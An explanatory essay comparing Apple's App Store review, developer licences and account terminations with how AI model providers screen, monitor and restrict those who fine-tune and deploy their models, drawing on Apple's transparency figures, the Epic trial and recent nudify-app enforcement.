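# App store review and developer bans as a precedent for controlling who fine-tunes and deploys frontier AI models

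## What does a platform gatekeeper control?

A platform gatekeeper is a company that decides which outside developers may reach users through its platform or build on its technology. A familiar example is Apple, whose App Store has been the main way to put other companies' software on an iPhone since 2008, and in most countries the only practical way. Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now hold a similar position. Many businesses sell products that run on another company's model, and that company, the model provider, sets the terms of use. Frontier models are the most capable of these models at any given time.

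Both sorts of gatekeeper use three controls. The first is pre-distribution review, in which the gatekeeper inspects an app, plugin or model before users can get it. The second is the developer licence, a contract that lets a developer use the platform's tools and distribution. A "ban" usually means that the gatekeeper has ended this licence. The third is technical limits on modification, which are built into the product and stop people from changing it regardless of what the contract allows. Gatekeepers also carry out post-hoc enforcement, in which they monitor products already in use and act against those that break the rules, often by ending the developer's licence.

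### From developer to phone

Suppose a small company has written an app that reminds patients to take their medicine. To sell it to iPhone owners, the company joins the Apple Developer Program and accepts Apple's licence agreement. Apple can already refuse the company at this stage. The company then submits the finished app. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), experts review every app and Apple scans each one for malware. The guidelines have five sections: safety, performance, business, design and legal.

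Some of these rules concern the developer as much as the software. If the company adds a drug dosage calculator, Apple will reject it, however accurate it is, unless the company is a drug manufacturer, hospital, university, health insurer, pharmacy or other approved body, or has clearance from a medicines regulator.

Apple keeps control over an app after approving it. Developers must describe new features to the reviewers when they update an app, and Apple removes apps that stop working or that their developers have abandoned. If a developer tries to trick the review process or steal user data, Apple removes the app and expels the developer from its developer programme.

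Apple enforces these decisions through code signing. Signing software computes a short fingerprint of the app's code and seals it with a secret key. The phone can check the seal but cannot make one. Before running an app, the phone computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the sealed one. The app will not run if anyone has altered the code or if the seal does not trace back to Apple.

Sideloading means installing software from outside the official store. People do it all the time on desktop computers, but Apple allows it on iPhones only in limited cases. A developer can put an app on a device with Xcode, Apple's programming tool, or share it with a small group. In the European Union, where the law requires more, developers can also distribute apps through rival stores or their own websites. Apple still puts these apps through notarisation, a reduced form of its review. Japan has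 required Apple and Google to permit alternative stores since December 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *As competition enforcers gather, they should open the app store gates*.

### From base model to user

Suppose the same company now wants an assistant that answers patients' questions. Training its own model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it buys access to a hosted model, which runs on servers belonging to the provider or a cloud company. The assistant sends each patient's question to the model and receives an answer through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on those servers.

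A provider can first refuse a company when it applies for an account. To open one, the company must accept an acceptable use policy, which lists what it may not do with the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 model developers and found that the policies legally bind users, that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable, and that developers rarely disclose how they enforce the rules.

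The company may then want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Model optimization* describes the most common method, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. This can save money, since a small tuned model can replace a large one on a narrow task. The developer uploads the examples, the provider's machines do the training, and the developer then compares the tuned model with the original on examples left out of the training.

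A host can intervene at two points, when it screens the training data and when it tests the tuned model. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning on its Azure cloud, screens the training data automatically. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the developer receives a message naming the category, such as violence or self-harm. After training, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful responses before making it available for deployment. A health company training on real conversations with depressed patients could plausibly fail the self-harm check even though its data is proper. That would be a false rejection, a decision to block something acceptable.

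These checks cover the data and the model but not the finished product. In the early years of its API, OpenAI reviewed applications before launch. Today much of a provider's scrutiny comes after launch, when every request still passes through its servers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the safeguards OpenAI itself applies. If the assistant ships inside an iPhone app, Apple reviews it too, so one product can have two gatekeepers.

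A provider can also withdraw a service from everyone, including developers who have broken no rules. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to the notice quoted in a developer forum thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

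Nearly all of these refusals depend on the provider running the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify it on their own machines. The developer needs no account for that, and nobody screens the training data. Contracts may still apply. Meta, for example, requires heavy users of its Llama models to sign licensing agreements (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026, *AI Neutrality*). But the provider can't block requests, because they don't pass through its servers. Model marketplaces such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their own pages (Gorwa and Veale 2024, *Moderating model marketplaces*), but they can't remove the copies people already have. People make many copies. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, since updated) cites Hugging Face's August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese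 company Alibaba.

### Protection and self-interest

Both kinds of gatekeeper justify their powers by the need to protect users from third parties, and the justification has substance. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group wary of app stores' power, agrees that unsecured computing platforms carry unacceptable risks to privacy, security and safety. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains how a downstream developer, meaning anyone who modifies a model that another company trained, can increase the danger by removing safeguards or adding capabilities, even by accident. But the paper describes verifiable cases of concrete harm as "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification.

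Both gatekeepers also earn money from developers. Apple takes a commission of up to 30 percent on many sales. Model providers charge developers for each use of a model, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) analyses a market in which downstream firms also pay for the computing power used for fine-tuning. So the gatekeeper benefits when developers thrive, up to a point.

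That point tends to come when the gatekeeper wants a developer's market for itself. Apple has repeatedly released apps and iPhone features that compete with software already in its store. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes a parallel in AI: Cursor, a coding tool, ran largely on Anthropic's models and was among Anthropic's best customers when Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product without its approval. When a company in this position refuses a developer and cites safety, the refusal may also protect its revenue, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason was decisive.

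### Zittrain's tethered appliances

The best-known account of why people accept such power is *The Future of the Internet* (Zittrain, 2008), published shortly before the App Store opened. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, compares two Apple products. The Apple II, a personal computer of the late 1970s, ran whatever its owners loaded onto it, and Apple had little idea what that would be. Zittrain calls such technology *generative* because it is open to contributions its maker never planned. The first iPhone ran only what Apple had chosen. "You don't want your phone to be like a PC," Steve Jobs told the launch audience. Zittrain calls this kind of device a *tethered appliance*, meaning that only the vendor and selected partners can easily modify it, and the vendor can keep changing it remotely after the sale.

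Open computers brought viruses, spam and identity theft as well as inventions. Zittrain argues that as these problems grow, ordinary people will come to prefer locked devices without being forced to. Zittrain saw the App Store as a way for Apple to harvest outsiders' ideas while keeping control, since developers would have to register and Apple would decide what went on the phone. This control would mean some lost invention, and it also posed a political danger, because anyone who can compel a device's maker can use the device for their own ends. Zittrain noted that police had already used in-car assistance systems to listen to the people inside. Zittrain's 2008 book, from which the essay is drawn, also predicted that tethered devices would overtake the open PC, and that PCs would themselves become appliances. In a blog post that July, *The appliancization of the PC*, Zittrain called this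 one of the book's "more contestable claims".

Critics replied at the time that people could own both locked and open devices. *Dr. Generative* (Grimmelmann and Ohm, 2010) endorsed generativity as the right theory but questioned how Zittrain had applied it to the iPhone. The App Store's growth supports that doubt, since Apple now counts millions of outside developers on a supposedly sterile device. Another of Zittrain's terms, "contingently generative", describes the iPhone better, because outsiders can invent for it only while the gatekeeper allows them to.

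By this standard a hosted model is more tightly tethered than an iPhone, because an iPhone's owner has the device, while an API customer depends on the provider for every answer. An open-weight model is closer to the Apple II. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* comes close to this argument when it complains that providers are moving more of a model's behaviour into weights that outsiders cannot edit, until the model becomes "an appliance you rent". However, it draws its historical lesson from the web server wars of the 1990s. When asked about parallels with AI in a 2026 interview, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, Zittrain talked about the open internet and did not mention app stores. He said the internet's lack of gatekeepers had let anyone build on it and exposed everyone to security risks.

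### Who has made the comparison

Few authors apply the lessons of app stores directly to AI models. Brookings comes closest, comparing model providers with Apple and Google as companies that compete with developers on their own platforms. But it focuses on competition and barely discusses whether reviewing or banning developers makes anyone safer. Ramzanali and Rajan name the App Store among platforms that have favoured their own products, but they base their remedy on net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider must carry all traffic on equal terms.

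Writers on safety look for precedents outside app stores. Williams and colleagues list the App Store among the places where AI applications reach the public, but they draw their case studies from medicines, aviation, chemicals and food. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*, compare AI providers' terms with those of social media companies. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024) does compare OpenAI's GPT Store, where developers publish customised versions of ChatGPT, to mobile app stores, and it treats how to govern such stores as an unsolved problem.

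The comparison between app stores and AI models has therefore mostly not been worked out, and a loose resemblance is not enough to justify it. A precedent applies to models only if they share the feature that made it succeed or fail. Code signing works because Apple controls the check that its phones run on every program. A company that hosts a model has equivalent control because every request reaches its servers. A company that publishes a model's weights has no such control, so the success of code signing is not evidence that the company could enforce a ban.

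The severity of a ban depends on the developer's alternatives. Expulsion from the App Store hurts because a developer has few other ways onto an iPhone. In March 2026 Brookings judged that a developer cut off by Anthropic could still turn to equally capable models from OpenAI or Google, or to cheap open-weight models from China. It also warned that all three American companies had terms against competitors and were moving toward the same business customers. Losing one provider would resemble losing the App Store only if the others also refused the developer, or if their models could not do the job.

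## How do App Store review and developer licences work, and what do they turn away?

### Joining the programme

Apple screens developers before it looks at their software. The company with the medicine reminder would first sign in with an Apple account, accept a general developer agreement and give its legal name, address and D-U-N-S number, a standard business identifier. Anyone who enrols through Apple's developer app must also show a driving licence or other government photo ID.

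Apple then checks the names against government sanctions lists, and keeps checking after admission in case a developer is added later. It also compares each new account with terminated accounts, to catch banned developers trying to enrol again under another name. Apple describes these checks in *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment that EU law requires it to publish. Apple refused more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025, according to its press release *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

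A company that passes the screening pays an annual fee and accepts the Developer Program License Agreement. This agreement is the developer licence, and its terms favour Apple. Under section 6.9, Apple may reject an app "for any reason", even if the app meets every published requirement. Section 7.6 bars developers from distributing their apps to iPhones in most other ways unless Apple signs a separate agreement. Apple also disclaims liability for profits a developer loses when it refuses an app. Following the published rules therefore doesn't give developers a right to a place in the store, however much they have spent on an app.

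### Inspecting an app

The company uploads its finished app along with a description, screenshots, and answers to questions about privacy and age suitability. If the app has a login, the company supplies a demo account so reviewers can sign in.

Software inspects the app first. It examines the compiled program without running it, scans the text and images, and then installs the app on a device and explores it. It looks for warning signs such as web addresses that Apple knows to be malicious, or code that could change the app after approval. It also checks the app and its developer against a database of earlier threats, which Apple has been building for more than a decade.

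A human reviewer then tries the app, with the scan results available. People are better than the scan at judging whether a feature makes sense. A scan can detect that a calculator app asks for microphone access, but Apple relies on a reviewer to recognize that a calculator doesn't need it. Reviewers pass hard cases to specialists or lawyers, and a board of senior executives has the final say on what enters the store.

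Apple completes 90 percent of reviews in less than 24 hours, according to its *App Review* page. It put its review staff at "over 500" in both 2023 and 2025, while annual submissions grew from 6.1 million in 2022 to 9.1 million in 2025. With exactly 500 staff working five days a week, each person would handle about 70 submissions a day, or one every seven minutes. The real pace may be slower, since Apple gives no upper figure for its staff. Many submissions are also updates to apps that Apple has seen before, but even so, few apps can be getting a long review from a person.

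Apple attributes a surge in submissions to AI coding tools. In June 2026 its chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke of "well over 1,000 submissions" an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that 'do not add value'*. Apple uses machine learning to direct its reviewers to suspicious apps.

When Apple rejects an app, it tells the developer which guideline the app broke. The developer can reply, fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal to the App Review Board. If an app is already in the store, Apple won't delay a bug fix over a guideline violation unless the violation raises a legal or safety issue. The developer can fix other violations in the next version. Apple's rules are otherwise a single list, so this exception is a rare sign of which ones it thinks can wait.

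An approval covers only the version that Apple inspected, so Apple reviews every update and forbids apps to download code that changes their features. But Apple acknowledges that it cannot monitor content inside other companies' apps, and much of that content comes from the developers' own servers. An app that gets its answers from a hosted AI model could therefore change its behavior without any new code for Apple to inspect.

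### What Apple rejects

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23 percent, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. An app that fails three times before passing counts as three rejections. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected, but this figure does not distinguish developers who fixed a fault from those who persuaded Apple that there was none.

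The table gives an example rule from each of the guidelines' five sections and the number of times Apple cited that section when rejecting a submission.

| Section | Example of a rule | Citations in 2025 | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | An app may not claim to measure blood pressure using only the phone's sensors | 151,159 | 5.6% |
| Performance | An app must be complete, without placeholder text or obvious crashes | 1,354,418 | 50.1% |
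| Business | An app that sells digital features must generally use Apple's payment system | 283,820 | 10.5% |
| Design | A new flashlight or fortune-telling app must offer something meaningfully different | 415,532 | 15.4% |
| Legal | An app must get permission before sharing personal data, including with AI companies | 495,673 | 18.3% |
| Other | | 4,145 | 0.2% |

Apple can cite several guidelines against one submission, so the citations add up to 2,704,747, well above the number of rejections. The percentages are therefore shares of citations. Apple cited safety rules against at most 7.2 percent of rejected submissions and performance rules against at most 64.7 percent.

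Some rejections outside the 7 percent that cite safety rules also protected users, because Apple files its privacy rules under Legal and its ban on hidden features under Performance. Apple counts more than 443,000 rejections for privacy violations and more than 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Adding these to the safety citations gives about 616,000, or 29 percent of rejections. Including another 371,000 submissions that copied other apps, were spam or misled users raises the share to 47 percent.

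These totals are rough. They count a submission twice if it broke both a privacy rule and a safety rule, and some of the privacy rejections probably concern paperwork, since Apple's list of common faults includes incomplete privacy policies and vaguely worded requests for data. But the totals leave out malware, which the guidelines cover under Performance and for which Apple gives no separate figure. They also leave out TestFlight, Apple's service for trying out unfinished apps, where Apple blocked more than 2.5 million submissions over fraud or security concerns.

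Even on the generous count, more than half of store rejections had nothing to do with protecting users from harm or deception. Many of the apps were unfinished, and over 40 percent of unresolved review issues fall under the rule on completeness, which covers crashes, placeholder content and missing information. The 23 percent rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how much dangerous software developers submit, and it doesn't prove that review keeps users safe.

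Some rules protect the store itself. Apple tightened its rule on repetitive apps in June 2026, and MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Apple had long told developers that it had enough fart, burp and flashlight apps. It now calls some of these categories "mediocre, low-quality, or low-effort", and warns that repeated submissions may lead to expulsion from the developer programme, the same penalty it uses against fraudsters. In other categories, such as dating apps and simple timers, it may remove existing apps that fail to attract customers. A store might reasonably remove unpopular apps, even though an unpopular timer endangers nobody.

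### Removing apps and ending licences

Apple accepts that review before release misses some problems, and some apps turn bad only afterwards. In a bait-and-switch, a developer submits a harmless app, such as a puzzle game, with a hidden trigger built in. Once Apple has approved the app, the developer activates the trigger and the game becomes, for example, a front for financial fraud. Apple scans published apps at intervals to catch such changes and sends suspicious ones back to human reviewers. Users, rival developers and officials can also report an app.

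Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for bait-and-switch tactics in 2025, compared with the 17,000 it reported for 2024. More developers may have tried these tactics, or Apple may have got better at catching them, but the two figures aren't enough to tell which.

Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025. It attributed 90,608 of the removals to fraud and 72,271 to a clean-up of outdated apps, together almost 98 percent of the total. It removed 360 apps under its rule on sexual and pornographic content, and 241 under its rule on content that users post.

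The rule on user content may matter more in future. In the same June 2026 update, Apple made developers explicitly responsible for removing posts that break its guidelines. A developer who falls short must offer a plan to improve, and Apple may pull the app until it sees results. MacRumors notes that Apple had already threatened to remove xAI's chatbot, Grok, under the earlier version of this rule.

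Removing an app from the store stops new downloads, but people who already have the app can usually keep using it, and the developer can submit something else. Ending the developer's licence is much harsher because the developer can no longer distribute any app through the store. Apple's enrolment checks are meant to stop banned developers from signing up again.

Apple terminated 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, less than half the 428,487 it terminated in 2022. It attributed 192,702 of the 2025 terminations to fraud and the other 333 to export controls. Few of these developers won their accounts back on appeal.

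Apple uses "fraud" as its label for section 3.2(f) of the licence, but its own summary of the section in *App Store* (2023) also includes "unfair" and "improper" business practices, such as unfair competition against other developers. Most of the terminated accounts may well have belonged to scammers, but some may have belonged to honest companies that Apple considered unfair. Apple does not break down the published total further, so it is impossible to tell from that figure how many accounts were in each group.

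Apple can end the licence of a developer who breaks any of its terms, even without alleging fraud. Its best-known termination, of the games company Epic in 2020, grew out of a dispute over payments.

### How far a revocation reaches

Apple most clearly demonstrated its power over software already on people's phones in January 2019, when it acted against Facebook under its enterprise licence, which is separate from the one that governs the App Store. Under the enterprise licence, Apple issues companies with digital certificates for signing apps that only their own staff will use (Apple, 2025). Apple doesn't review these apps. An iPhone will run them as long as the certificate is valid, which it periodically checks with Apple.

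Facebook had used its certificate to distribute an app to the public. The news site TechCrunch reported on 29 January that Facebook had been paying people aged 13 to 35, none of them employees, up to $20 a month to install Facebook Research, an app that gave the company extensive access to the data passing through their phones. Apple called this a clear breach of the agreement and revoked the certificate within a day.

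The revocation disabled Facebook's internal apps as well as the research app, because Facebook had signed them all under the same enterprise certificate. Employees lost the test versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, along with apps for things like shuttle buses and the lunch menu. The public versions of Facebook's apps kept working because Facebook distributed them through the App Store rather than under the enterprise certificate. Apple restored Facebook's access the next day. That same week it briefly revoked Google's enterprise certificate over a similar data-gathering app, with similar results for Google's staff.

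Revocation is a blunt tool. Apple could revoke a certificate almost at once, without going to court, and this also disabled copies already installed. But it could not stop the offending app this way without also stopping the harmless ones that relied on the same certificate. Apple was also poorly placed to find the offending app, because it did not review enterprise apps. Facebook had been running the programme since 2016, and Apple revoked the certificate only after journalists had reported on the programme.

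Apple appears to hold a similar power over ordinary apps. The law firm Freeths, in *"One more thing…" and 76,000 Words*, reads the standard developer licence as allowing Apple to revoke an app's certificate and disable the app on users' devices. Freeths calls this Apple's "kill switch".

### When governments use the same control

When a company can remove any app, governments have a convenient target for pressure. In 2025 Apple removed 2,045 apps in response to government demands. Russia accounted for 1,213 (59 percent), Vietnam for 335 and mainland China for 196. Eighteen other countries and territories accounted for the remaining 301.

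These removals are only about 1 percent of the total, but the number of apps is a weak measure of what people lost. An illegal gambling game and a country's main independent news app would each count as one. The effect is limited, though, because Apple removes an app only where the government making the demand has jurisdiction.

A government demand to remove an app goes first to Apple's lawyers, who work with the review team. According to Apple, the reviewers check whether the app breaks Apple's own guidelines. If it does, Apple follows its usual process, which can mean removing the app or ending the developer's licence. If there is a valid legal basis or a government order, Apple may remove the app from the local store. An official can therefore get an app removed without a legal basis if Apple agrees that it breaks one of Apple's own rules, some of which are very broad. The guidelines forbid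 content that is "just plain creepy", for example, and Apple tells developers that it will know what crosses the line when it sees it.

ICEBlock is an example of the second way. The app let people report sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants, and alerted other users nearby. Apple approved it in spring 2025. On 2 October, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the Justice Department had demanded that day that Apple remove it, and that Apple had complied. Bondi argued that the app put officers in danger. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, denied this and compared the app to speed-trap warnings in driving apps.

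Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. In its notice to Aaron, it cited the guideline on objectionable content, which prohibits defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited material, and said people could use the app to harm officers. Neither Apple nor Bondi cited a court order. The safety concern may have been sincere, as a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas the week before. But Apple had known what the app did when it approved it, and the guideline was an odd one to apply to a map of sightings. Aaron sued Bondi and other officials that December, arguing that they had violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple.

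Apple does not include ICEBlock among the government demands it reports for 2025, although the attorney general publicly took credit for the app's removal. Apple lists 39 removals for the United States and says all were apps from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It withdrew them to comply with an act of Congress and restored them in February after an executive order.

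## How often does review miss harm or block harmless software?

A gatekeeper reviewing software can mistakenly approve something harmful or reject something harmless. People may disagree about which mistake it has made, as they did over ICEBlock. Apple's transparency report gives the number of rejections, but no estimate of how many were mistaken or how many harmful apps were approved. The evidence has to come from a trial, outside investigations and appeals, and all of it is incomplete.

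### Reviewers and their workload

Much of what outsiders know about the quality of App Review comes from Epic Games' antitrust case against Apple, which went to trial in a California federal court in May 2021. Apple mostly won. Epic, the maker of Fortnite, wanted to show that review did too little for safety to justify Apple's control over distribution. In a pre-trial filing, Epic Games (2021) called the process "cursory" and argued that it approved apps that broke Apple's rules and rejected apps that followed them.

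Apple was receiving about 100,000 submissions a week at the time and had 500 people to review them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). That is 200 submissions per reviewer, or one every 12 minutes in a 40-hour week. (The same sum for 2025 gives about seven minutes.)

Review times vary widely around the average. Trystan Kosmynka, the head of App Review, testified that "some take hours, some up to a minute", according to AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display*. iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers* reports that the last app he had personally reviewed took five minutes. About 60 percent of reviews were of updates.

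*Apple and Epic's Proposed Findings of Fact* (Tsai, 2021) quotes David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur who had fought Apple over his company's email app. Hansson wrote that reviewers typically handle 50 to 100 apps a day and start the job with no technical background. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers linked developers' complaints about inconsistent decisions to the number of apps that "only 500 human reviewers" had to handle. She found that Apple had been slow to hire more people or adopt automated tools.

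Apple rejected between 33 and 36 percent of submissions from 2017 to 2019, and about 40 percent in 2020. Both sides cited rejection rates at trial, but the court pointed out that these rates don't show how often Apple made mistakes, since it might have had good or bad reasons for each decision. The rate was lower in 2025, at 23 percent, but that may be because developers are submitting better apps or because busier reviewers are letting more through.

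The court cited one error rate, from Philip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, who had put it at around 15 percent in 2015. The judge considered this "relatively small", but Apple was receiving about five million submissions a year by the end of that decade, so a 15 percent error rate would have meant 750,000 wrong decisions annually. The court did not explain what counted as an error, so the figure can't be divided into missed harm and false rejections.

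Epic's lawyers confronted Kosmynka with apps that should never have passed, including a school-shooting game and an app that involved firing cannons at protesters. In an internal email, Kosmynka had written that he was "dumbfounded" that reviewers missed the school-shooting game. He testified that Apple catches the vast majority of problems and misses "a small fraction", according to the legal news service Courthouse News. That claim is hard to check because the examples came from customer complaints, which cover only the bad apps that somebody noticed and reported. Kosmynka also did not know how well Google's reviewers did, so the court had no obvious benchmark.

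### How much does iOS do by itself?

Hurried reviews would matter less if the phone itself stopped dangerous apps. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who testified for Epic, argued that it mostly does, and that review adds only "minimal additional security benefits" to those of the operating system, according to Courthouse News' *Apple Overstates Security Benefits of App Store Business Model, Expert Testifies*.

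The argument depends on how iOS treats an app once it is on the phone. Each app runs in a sandbox, which blocks it from reaching other apps' data or using the camera unless the user agrees. The sandbox works the same way wherever the app came from. Apple also scans for known malware and requires developers to sign their code, and neither protection needs a human reviewer. Mickens pointed to the Mac as a precedent, since its owners can install programs that Apple has never reviewed and Apple still advertises it as secure.

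Apple's witnesses replied that a sandbox can't protect people from their own mistakes. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave the example of malware that poses as a dating app and asks to see the user's photos, which seems reasonable. Once the user agrees, it encrypts the photos and demands a ransom. The sandbox has worked as designed, because the user gave permission. Aviel Rubin, Apple's security expert, argued that it was unwise to let people download malicious apps and rely on blocking those apps' requests afterwards. Rubin also defined security more broadly than Mickens did, to include fraud, privacy and offensive content.

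The court accepted that all of the main protections against malware except review work independently of the App Store. But it agreed with Apple that human review plays "a meaningful role" against deception, because a reviewer can check that an app is what its developer says it is and requests only the access it needs. Epic had not explained how iOS could stop such deception. Mickens conceded that the operating system doesn't protect users from scams or offensive content, and that taking these into account might change his opinion of human review.

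The experts disagreed less than they seemed to, because Mickens's strong case was about software that tries to break into the phone, and Apple's was about software that deceives the user.

The court had much less evidence of how large the benefit of review was. It called Epic's examples of bad apps largely anecdotal because Epic hadn't shown how many bad apps there would be without review. Apple couldn't supply that comparison either. The court gave little weight to Federighi's claim that Macs had a malware problem compared with iPhones, after he acknowledged that Apple had tools for collecting malware data only on Macs.

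PC Gamer's *Apple employs 500 people to check every single App Store submission manually* quotes a passage crediting App Review for the iPhone's small share of malware infections in 2018. The iPhone had 0.85 percent of infections and Android had 47.15 percent. These are shares of all infections, so they partly depend on how many phones of each type people own. The court also noted that Android had weaker sandboxing and did not certify apps in the same way. Either difference could lower the iPhone's share even without reviewers.

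Gonzalez Rogers thought Apple could get the benefits of review without being the only distributor, because it could inspect an app and then return it to the developer to distribute elsewhere.

### Criticism from Apple's fraud team

Some of the harshest criticism of App Review came from inside Apple. 9to5Mac reported that Eric Friedman, who led the company's Fraud Engineering Algorithms and Risk unit, compared its defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". He also said review was more like the person who greets visitors at a Hawaiian airport than the dog that sniffs for drugs. His team thought the reviewers were under pressure to work quickly and could not stop sophisticated attackers.

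9to5Mac found it unclear whether Friedman meant only the automated checks or the whole process. According to Epic's filing, his team called the process a "wetware rate limiting service", which suggests that he included the human reviewers. Wetware is engineers' slang for people, so the team was saying that reviewers slowed submissions down and did little else.

Epic chose these quotations to help its case, and some date from 2017 or earlier. Apple has since improved its tools, and the court noted that evidence about apps changing their behaviour after review seemed to predate Apple's use of software that runs an app and monitors what it does. But some apps in the store in 2021 supported Friedman's view, including one that shouldn't have required sophisticated tools to catch. The developer Kosta Eleftheriou found that an app called KeyWatch opened on a blank screen with an "Unlock now" button,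 which brought up a subscription for $8 a week. The app did not work.

### Nudify apps and the October 2026 rules

More recently, app review has missed "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photos of real people into fake nude or sexual images. Apple has long banned such apps, yet people kept finding them in its store throughout 2026.

In April, the Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cited a January news report on an investigation that had found dozens of such apps in Apple's and Google's stores. The letter described the effects on children, including at a middle school where students were scared to come to class after fake nude photos of their classmates had circulated. In May, a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in the coalition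 that is unrelated to Epic Games.

In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five. The developers advertised the apps mainly as face-swapping tools, but Chiu's investigators found that they could put a person's face onto an explicit image or generate fake nudity, TechSpot reported. Chiu accused Apple and Google of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images, because the companies hosted the apps, processed the payments and kept a share.

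Tsai (2026), in *San Francisco Demands Removal of Nudify Apps*, quotes a WIRED report that some nudify apps carried ratings suitable for children. Tsai also notes that researchers tested 155 apps and found that 70 percent could make face-swaps with nude images. The researchers chose which apps to test, so this is not an error rate for App Review, but it suggests more than a few unlucky oversights. If an app advertises face-swapping, a reviewer can try it with an explicit picture and see whether the app blocks it.

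Apps that reveal their real purpose only after approval are harder to catch. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes another WIRED investigation, which found a network of more than 400 domains and apps. The people behind it appeared to have been publishing nudify apps for about a year, at times dozens a week.

Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Guideline 1.2, its rule on user-posted content, now explicitly covers intimate images made or shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Apps must prevent and remove such images. Developers who fail to fix violations after Apple notifies them risk removal from the store, according to Rijo (2026, *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*).

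Apple also added guideline 2.5.19, which bans apps that misrepresent their purpose during review and reveal harmful features after approval. The penalties are removal of the app and expulsion from the developer programme (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*).

Apple acknowledged in its announcement that it had already prohibited nudify apps and hidden features. Developers who tricked reviewers already faced expulsion. Tsai argues that App Review can't defend against bait-and-switch apps, so stronger guidelines don't address the problem. This is persuasive about detection, because a new rule doesn't help a reviewer see a hidden feature. The change to guideline 1.2 may achieve more, since it puts the duty on developers, who can see more of what people make with their apps than Apple can. But that only works with developers who want to stay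 in the store. Apple has to catch the others' apps after release, and nobody knows how many it misses.

### Apps that build other apps

Guideline 2.5.2, an older rule, also covers apps that change after approval, and it has led to complaints that Apple blocks harmless software. Apps must be self-contained and may not "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality".

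Apple's developer licence in force in August 2020 made exceptions that let apps download some kinds of code, as long as the code didn't change the app's main purpose or bypass the phone's security. Apps for learning to program had more freedom. They could download and run code if the user could view and edit all of it and the running program filled no more than 80 percent of the screen.

AI coding tools fit these rules badly. With Replit or Vibecode, a user can ask for new software and run it inside the same app. In March 2026 Apple blocked updates to both under guideline 2.5.2, according to Gadget Hacks' *Apple App Store Takedown Lawsuit Explained*. Another developer, identified there only as Amin, tried to comply by moving part of the process into a browser window. Apple rejected the update and then removed the app.

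Apple replied that it objects to apps that build and run other apps on the phone, not to apps built with AI. A developer can submit an AI-written app for review and get it approved in the usual way.

These rejections were probably correct under the wording of guideline 2.5.2, but Apple's case is weaker when judged by harm. Gadget Hacks does not report that Replit or Vibecode had injured anyone, and the iPhone's sandbox would still confine whatever a user built. The risk would grow if users could share their creations, because the host app would then be a small app store without reviewers. Apple also had a competing interest, as it had recently added AI coding features to its own tool, Xcode. Xcode is technically different because it runs on a Mac and the apps it produces still go through review, but the rule does hold back Apple's rivals.

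After Apple removed an AI coding app, its developer sued the company. Gadget Hacks could not confirm the plaintiff's full name, the court or the legal claims, and its report covers only the filing of the suit. It explains why the suit is unlikely to succeed. Less than three weeks earlier, a federal judge in California had permanently dismissed a similar claim by the music-streaming app Musi, ruling that Apple's licence lets it remove an app "with or without cause" if it gives notice. Another California judge had dismissed a video-editing developer's claims, citing Apple's "considerable discretion" over what it sells.

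These rulings make lawsuits a poor way to discover mistakes. If the contract lets Apple remove an app without cause, the judge doesn't have to decide whether the app was harmful, so a developer could lose even if the removal was an error.

### What appeals can and cannot show

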